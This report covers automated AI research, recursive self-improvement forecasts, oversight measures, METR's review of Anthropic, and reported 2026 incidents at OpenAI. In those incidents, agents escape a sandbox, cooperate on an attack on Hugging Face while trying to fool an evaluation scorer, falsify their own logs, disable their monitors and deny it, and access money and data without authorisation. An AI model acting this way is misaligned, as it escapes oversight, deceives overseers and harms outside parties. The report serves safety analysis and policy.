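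Training runs at leading companies can last three months or more. From the third doubling on, each doubling in the example takes less time than that. To keep that pace, companies would have to train much faster, or keep improving a model without starting again. Ord expects generation times to reach some minimum. If they do, growth could speed up for a while, then settle at a very fast but steady percentage rate, and eventually level off.

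Long training runs would give testers time to examine every model. If each generation took at least three months, a 14-day test would take up no more than about 15% of it. But at ten times today's pace, each new model would contain two and a half years' worth of today's progress, and testers would have no intermediate models to learn from. Ord lists this lack of intermediate models among the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

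The economist Philip Trammell describes another limit in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already a billion of them. Trammell considers this implausible because adding researchers speeds up research only if they can divide it into useful pieces, work on them at the same time and combine the results. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but the title of his article suggests it could come later.

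Each of these limits would affect testers differently:

| What slows AI progress | What it means for testers |
|---|---|
| Too little computing power for experiments | Safety tests compete with other research for the same chips |
| Tasks that only people can do | People still see part of the work and may notice problems |
| Long training runs | Each model stays around long enough to test but may differ greatly from the last |
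| Limits on parallel work | Adding more AI testers also helps less |

### Has the acceleration already started?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more people or chips. In the September version of their paper, they multiply three quantities:

- how much software improves when research effort grows, which they put at about 1
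- how much research effort grows when AI improves, which nobody has measured well
- how much AI improves when its software improves, which they put at about 6.5

The product has to be above 1, so the unknown quantity has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

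The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

But the recent gain per point could be higher than the average. If productivity grew only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and reached fourfold over the last six, the recent gain would be more than 15% per point. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, which makes a recent rise more plausible but doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without more chips.

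A temporary burst could also look like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Once AI has made the easy gains, progress depends again on the parts it can't improve. For similar reasons, Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He suggests also tracking how short the generation time has become and requiring leading companies to report it.

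### What forecasters and researchers expect

Forecasts of full automation vary by several years. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that AI systems will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028 if the recent trend in METR's time horizons continues. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described superintelligence arriving in 2027. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the group's newer model to eight parameters and predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of months away.

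Automation might not then cause an explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed a large group of researchers about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent didn't expect this but gave it a substantial chance. In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave it 8%.

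Forethought is more confident about the longer run. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives 65% for the loop in which AI designs better chip technology and 80% for the loop in which AI helps produce more chips. The hardware loops would be slower, so they would leave testers more time even if they were more likely to work.

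Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. Twenty ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, yet 16 expressed doubts at some point about whether the improvements would be self-reinforcing. These views are compatible, because research could become dangerously fast without a runaway feedback loop. Nearly all interviewees expected AI to improve faster than people could evaluate it.

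Field suggests three possible reasons why company researchers tend to expect more than academics do. They have watched their own models beat expectations, people who believe in the technology are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a financial interest in hype. Most interviewees who discussed the matter expected companies to keep their best research models internal, which would leave outside testers with less time than the equations suggest.

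### The sceptics' case

Some critics doubt that the loop can close. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains are concentrated in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Better performance on these tasks doesn't show that models are gaining the other skills they would need to improve themselves. He also uses the comparison to a microphone and speaker, but in his version the feedback ends in noise, because many copies of one model tend to settle on the same ideas and a closed loop has no outside source of new ones.

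Several of Field's interviewees also thought that AI would need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or research taste. Others thought that models already have these skills to some degree and will keep improving at them. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study support the first view for now, but a few failures in 2026 are weak evidence about the models of 2028.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several philosophers who similarly think that arguments for an explosion assume rapidly accelerating growth without enough support. The ranges for r lend some support to this criticism.

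But testers could run out of time even if sceptics of runaway growth are right. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to speed up easily checked work such as software than to speed up work broadly. Models might then become much better at writing training code and finding security flaws while improving only slowly at choosing which experiments to run. Ord writes that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no explosion in the mathematical sense, would bring a decade of progress every year.

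### How long results last and how long testers have to study a problem

A safety result describes one model under certain conditions, and it becomes less informative as models change. Suppose a result stays useful for two doublings of software quality, and four doublings separate the first model that sabotages research clumsily from one that can do it without being caught. Testers would then have four doublings to study sabotage while they could still detect it.

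Both assumptions are invented, but they show how strongly the time available depends on the forecast. The first column uses Chan, Winter and colleagues' example, and the last uses a λ of 0.8 and a β of 1:

| | Progress speeds up (r = 1.39) | Progress is steady (r = 1) | Progress slows down (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life of a result, from the start | 8 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| Useful life of a result, after seven doublings | 5 weeks | 9 months | 26 months |
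| Time to study sabotage, from the start | 12 months | 18 months | 22 months |
| Time to study sabotage, after five doublings | 3 months | 18 months | 45 months |

The three forecasts initially give similar estimates of how long a test result stays useful, but their estimates later diverge greatly. If a result is useful only until five weeks after the test begins, a 14-day test would leave three weeks to act on it.

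The table also shows that the later a dangerous skill first appears, the less time researchers have to study it. If models start to sabotage research clumsily before the acceleration, researchers might have a year to build and compare detection methods, but only about three months if the skill appears after five doublings. Slower progress lengthens both periods, whether the cause is a shortage of chips, ideas becoming harder to find or a deliberate slowdown. According to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

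The time to improve the tests would shrink as well. The UK AI Security Institute improved its sabotage tests over three rounds in seven months. At ten times today's pace, seven months of progress would take three weeks.

### Can AI speed up the testing?

Testers could use the same automated researchers as everyone else. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that AI could accelerate safety research, and that defences might keep pace with risks in largely digital fields. They contrast this with biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Most tests of research conduct are digital, so testing has a better chance of keeping pace.

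Some testing should be easy to speed up. AI can write scenarios, run thousands of them at once and flag suspicious transcripts. Even the three million runs needed to rule out a one-in-a-million event could happen in parallel, given enough chips. Testers can also prepare scenarios before a new model exists.

Other parts of a test depend on people. Suppose a 14-day test takes ten days of computer work and four days for people to interpret the results. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the test still takes five days, or about a third of the ninth doubling. For the test to take only a tenth of that doubling, the same share as at the start, people would have to finish their part in half a day.

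Testers could finish in time by checking much less or by letting AI interpret more of the results. The second option would require them to establish how far they can trust the AI while they still have time to compare its judgements with their own.

Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate capabilities research first, and its results are easier to check. The balance could shift if companies gave safety testing a large share of their automated researchers and chips. Even then, a new kind of failure would take longer to deal with than a familiar one, because someone would first have to recognise it and work out how to test for it.

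## What can be observed only where the systems are at work?

Companies sometimes recognise a new kind of failure only after they start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When a limited group inside the company used it, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access.

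Other properties belong to the whole research operation, not to any one model. These include how fast a company is improving its models, whether people keep up with the checking, and what thousands of agents do when they work side by side for weeks.

Observing systems during real work also partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness. In November 2026 METR reported on 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell them apart, often because something in the environment looked fake. Real work takes place in a real environment, although a model may still suspect that it is fake.

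### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI's work for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that the research needs and the oversight it gets. Oversight capacity is how much oversight a company could achieve with its staff, expertise and tools, though the company may not use all of that capacity.

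Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 code changes a week, and 300 of them are risky enough to need careful review. The engineers have time to review 200, but they are in a hurry and review only 120, leaving 180 unreviewed. They have time to review 80 of those. Reviewing the other 100 would require more reviewers or better tools.

Automation can make the gap narrower or wider. Agents leave much fuller records of their work than people do, and a company can watch them continuously, which employees would not accept. AI can also help review that work. But agents produce more work to review, and people may lose the expertise to review it. Faster progress makes each decision matter more, since the next training run may bring a larger jump in capabilities. The time that automation saves may go into making models more capable instead of checking them.

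### Measures a company could take

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. Five are experiments, two are staff surveys, three track daily operations and four describe the organisation. These are the most relevant to oversight:

| Measure | What it can reveal | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the most important choices | A short survey at each decision, once the company has chosen which decisions count | Staff may play down AI's role |
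| Researchers' time | How much time goes into checking AI's work | Tracking software and privacy protections | An hour of review may be careful or careless |
| Defects that escaped review | How much faulty work gets through | The most effort of the oversight measures | It counts only faults that someone finds |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems try to undermine real research | Monitoring tools and computing power | Systems may hide, and some incidents are misunderstandings |
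| Planted subversion | What share of attempts the company would catch | A realistic copy of the company's systems | It doesn't show whether models would try unprompted |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without a person's approval | Collecting and updating the rules of every team | Agents may not keep to the list |
| Safety and capability progress | Whether automation helps one more than the other | Low for surveys and benchmarks, high for controlled trials | Safety progress is harder to measure |

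The survey on high-stakes decisions would cover choices such as launching a large training run or releasing a model. Staff would report whether AI had supplied the options, done the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They would also report how anyone had checked its contribution. These details matter because a person can sign a decision that a model has in effect already made. The answers would reveal a lot about a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

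To measure defects, a company would take random samples of the AI's code changes, data analyses and training logs. It would record what review each had received and when anyone found a defect. A rising defect rate suggests that the oversight gap is growing. If the amount of review has stayed the same, it also suggests that the work now needs more oversight. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but researchers may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific result, and may find one only long afterwards.

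The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. If one reviewer finds 40 faults, another finds 30 and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten remain. This works only if the two reviewers tend to miss different things. If the reviewers were two copies of the same model, 28 of the faults they found might be the same, which would put the total at about 43. They would have found 42 together, so the company would expect only one more fault, even if there were many that the model could not detect.

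Counts of subversion incidents are hard to interpret without an estimate of how many go unnoticed. A company can estimate this by instructing a model to undermine the research in a controlled copy of its systems and measuring the share of attempts its monitors catch. If the monitors catch 60% of these planted attempts and 12 real ones in the same quarter, the real total is about 20. If better monitors catch 90% the next quarter, the company will count 18 incidents even though the models behave as before. The true totals could be higher if real attempts are harder to spot than planted ones. METR has red-teamed the internal monitoring systems of OpenAI and Anthropic.

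A permission list records which actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each one needs. If more actions are allowed without review, the company is probably relying more on automation and needs more oversight. Compiling the list is easier than running a defect study. But the list only shows what the systems are allowed to do, and several of the agents in the 2026 incidents broke the rules or misunderstood them.

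A company could compare safety progress with capability progress by testing its models on both kinds of research task and asking each team how much AI helps. If AI doubled the pace of capability research but made safety research only 30% faster, two years would bring progress that would have taken four years at the old pace in capabilities, but 2.6 years in safety. Chan and colleagues think safety could fall behind in this way because it is harder to measure.

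They recommend using several measures together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while the defect rate in its work was rising, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is a rare outside measurement of a whole research operation, but it covered capability progress, not safety progress. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that quotes the study at length, METR could examine material including benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff numbers, spending on agents and internal documents about autonomous research. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

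METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had therefore made roughly two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

Anthropic had recently published an estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration. METR's estimate was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Someone who studied only the public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

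METR's overall judgement was less precise than the confidence interval. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The interval does not account for uncertainty about the index itself, which focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The comparison also depends on the earlier period being typical. If a company's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the ratio is 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and 13 points would have been typical, the ratio is only about 1.5.

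METR might also have underestimated the acceleration. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR mentions signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and adds that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, so the 80% depends on METR's judgement about other possible causes.

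AI still contributed mostly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The need for oversight can therefore grow well before any model runs projects alone.

### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates than METR did. According to The Indian Express, those who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was twice the multiple staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

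METR considered these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls, answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. The two figures could both be right. If AI made about half of the work (52%) 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work would take 0.48 + 0.52/12 ≈ 0.52 of the original time, so the company would be about 1.9 times as fast. The employees may also have overestimated the gain.

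Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI made them work about three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed and value can differ because a researcher who can draw three times as many charts may not need most of them. In a review also published in May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

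Controlled experiments would be more reliable, but they have become harder to run. METR found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. It began a larger experiment in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported that the results were an unreliable guide to the current effect. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most don't take part, the experiment will underestimate the benefit.

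Counting output avoids relying on people's opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. Using standard economic models, he calculated that coding agents alone would more than double it if each line is as good and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is doubtful because agents can easily write more code than a task needs. A defect study could help to check it.

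### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

Outsiders can therefore see the 1.9 estimate and its interval, but they can't check much of the evidence behind the 80% figure. They also can't check much of the evidence for METR's finding that no major shortage of computing power, data or new ideas seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. If the evidence were public, other researchers could look for a bottleneck that METR missed.

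Publishing the hidden evidence might not have settled the matter. METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. But without it, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat published. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since a report about the dangers of acceleration should not cause more of it. But that reason doesn't rule out letting a second group or a government check the work confidentially.

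Such a check would be useful because a company's public account may be incomplete. METR also compared Anthropic's August public risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it depends on companies for access and uses their models for free.

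### What the companies count

By Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development work that Claude led, on Epoch AI's scale, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The share depends on a cut-off between two levels of a subjective scale. If a quarter of the work was just below the cut-off in March, a modest improvement could have moved all of it across by August. Claude could also improve a great deal at tasks it already led while the share stayed at 26%. A straight-line forecast from these figures would therefore be risky.

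OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate on internal research tasks doubled between March and October. Readers can't use this estimate to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, whose figure describes who does the work rather than how often it succeeds.

Neither figure measures oversight, because Claude could lead half of Anthropic's research under careful supervision or a tenth of it with almost none. Companies could help by publishing the defect rate for AI-led work next to the rate for human-led work.

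### Failures that appeared during long work

The long-running model that OpenAI paused had kept going where earlier models gave up. In one case, the company asked it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun and to post its results only on Slack. The model found a way out of its closed environment after about an hour and published its results on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

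OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long sessions. When it trained the model to retain them, the model stayed aligned for longer. A short test can't reveal this kind of fault because it ends before the model loses the instructions.

Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows whole sessions. Its older safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, and a series of acceptable steps can still lead to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI then replayed some of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

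On 20 July 2026, the company wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators linked other activity by OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Those agents had been working on cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, so the company's statement did not cover them.

### More than a thousand agents together

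Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the Hugging Face incident for METR over six days at OpenAI and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their evaluation. Some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't contain the check they were trying to get past, so the attack didn't help them.

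Much of what the agents did required a group. They divided the work, followed one another's instructions and traded help. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents also took on goals that others suggested, and some joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

Running more agents makes rare discoveries much more likely. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others. The chance that at least one agent finds a way is 3% in a test of 300 agents and 95% in a run of 30,000. Once one agent has found a way, the others no longer need to find one themselves. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations.

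The incident also damaged the evidence people would normally use to investigate it. Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though always on a small scale. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators' data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

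### How OpenAI missed the warning signs

OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent gained internet access it was not supposed to have. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Their repairs happened to wipe out the agents' message board, but the leaders restarted the evaluations without understanding what had happened, and the agents had built a new board by 8 July. A security alert led to the discovery on 19 July.

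The first message therefore came 68 days before the discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The company partly failed to use the capacity it had, since someone had seen the behaviour but the information didn't reach the people who could have stopped it. A 68-day delay would be more serious if progress sped up. In the example of an intelligence explosion with an r of 1.39, the delay would be half as long as the first doubling of software quality, but more than four times as long as the ninth.

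Outside researchers at METR had already warned about something similar. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. This was a judgement about what could happen, and the events of July provided much stronger evidence about how agents behave and how long a company can take to notice.

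OpenAI might have found part of the problem in its training records. It later found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run for the main model in the incident. But it searched with monitors it had improved after the attack to detect these behaviours, which nobody had known to look for in May.

### The October disclosures

In OpenAI's later cases, agents disabled the monitoring itself. On 3 October, an agent switched off alerts to the security team during a repair. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it applied that instruction to the alerts too. On 6 October, another agent removed its own monitor while moving code from one project to another, then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other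 cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI doesn't yet know whether these agents were overzealous or tend to avoid monitoring. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. A permission list would have helped only if the system enforced it. The false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. A company that tracked subversion incidents would have to decide whether to count both cases, and that decision would affect the trend it reported.

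By the middle of October OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of which happened in May or June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that OpenAI discovered three of the four newest only in August or September. In one, a model found and spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, a model downloaded hospital data without authorisation after a website blocked its first request. The AI system that graded this task did not consistently flag the unauthorised download, so training on its grades could have rewarded that behaviour.

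The concentration of incidents in May and June doesn't prove that OpenAI's agents behaved worse then. The company searched that period closely after the July attack and may not have found every incident from later months. It also added safeguards over the summer, which may have reduced the number of incidents. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would need to know how much agent activity from each month it had searched and what share of incidents its search would have found.

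Detection seems to have become faster. OpenAI discovered both cases of weakened monitoring on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). But neither was severe enough to trigger an automatic stop to the agent's work. OpenAI has since changed its automatic reviewer so that it stops work when an agent tries to disable monitoring.

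## What testing should come before a system is put to work on AI research?

Companies have usually tested a model most thoroughly just before releasing it. That is a sensible time to check whether the public could misuse it, but too late to check whether it is safe to use for AI research, because by then it may have spent months working on its successor. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models were behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. The first finished training in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October, so the first could have worked on both of the others before any public release.

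Anthropic, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), acknowledges that misaligned models inside AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe another danger, which doesn't require misalignment, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. Research agents have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could quietly influence later systems.

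### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a policy that describes how good at AI research a model must become before it calls for stronger safeguards. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025:

| Threshold | What it takes to cross it | What follows |
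|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: full substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Fuller logging of AI development, stronger security, alignment assessments and published risk reports |
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research | The same |
| Google: acceleration level 1 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A safety case before release or high-risk internal use, and stronger security |
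| Google: automation level 1 | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with the strictest security |
| OpenAI: High | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI: Critical | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or brings a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI plans no release |

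Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, which is a ninefold gain. A doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that it clarified this in April because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. Twice the productivity would be easier to reach, since it doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

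Several of these thresholds can't serve as a test before internal use, because a company can cross them only by using the model. Google's lower threshold requires AI to have already sped up progress, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up has to last for months. Anthropic also counts an acceleration it expects, which could give an earlier warning but would require the company to predict how useful a new model will be.

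Google uses tests that raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold. It also uses records of its own progress, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. But the only firm deadline for fully assessing a new model is its first external deployment. Google promises a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before high-risk internal use of a model that has crossed a research threshold, but it may not know that a model needs one if it hasn't assessed the model yet.

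Google also tracks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight, which is closer to the safety properties this report covers. Models that reach this level get periodic risk assessments that cover high-risk internal use. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the 2026 changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

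Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it is already using internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly. This rule does not require the company to stop using the model in the meantime.

OpenAI comes closest to promising to stop development, because it requires adequate safeguards to develop a model at the Critical level. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company never defines which safeguards would be adequate.

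Anthropic used to make a similar promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, partly because it saw little sense in pausing alone while competitors moved ahead. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

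### METR's review of a risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how hard it is to establish that a model is below such a threshold. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. But its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

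In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The most important question in the survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 had put the chance at 40% or at zero. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

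Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up similarly with those who had given the reassuring answer, so it was more likely to correct mistakes that made the model look dangerous than mistakes that made it look safe. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

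One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although only 15 had said it did not. In its original review, METR called this a significant fault, but it removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from its title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording and a larger sample. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all sincerely answered no, the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who would answer yes would be about 17%. METR also doubts that people can judge the limits of a model they have hardly used.

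The argument also had problems that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic considered the lack of full automation enough to conclude that the risk was low. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

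METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had its own test results, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence, but no one has months of use to draw on when deciding whether to start using a model.

The review was also slow. METR began it on 6 March and sent Anthropic both versions 52 days later. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow redactions and no veto.

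### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR's point about acceleration without full automation became more pressing in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In a comment that the newsletter writer thezvi quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

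Anthropic has not accepted this. In an updated filing for its stock market listing, it said it had not found any current model to be past the threshold, but was still evaluating the data and might cross it soon. It also admitted in the filing that it has not always recognised major accelerations immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stands against its policy, ETV Bharat reported.

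METR's estimate doesn't settle the dispute, since its confidence interval includes values on both sides of double speed. The choice of baseline could also change whether the estimate exceeds that threshold. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress the company made without significant help from AI. If AI had already made research 10% faster during METR's baseline period, the estimate would rise from 1.9 to about 2.1. If Anthropic had progressed faster in some earlier period, the estimate would be lower.

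The policy's requirement about the cause is easier to meet. It has to be plausible that AI is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, which fits METR's finding. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR thinks the pace could increase further by default, but this is a forecast, so the two sides could disagree even with the same data.

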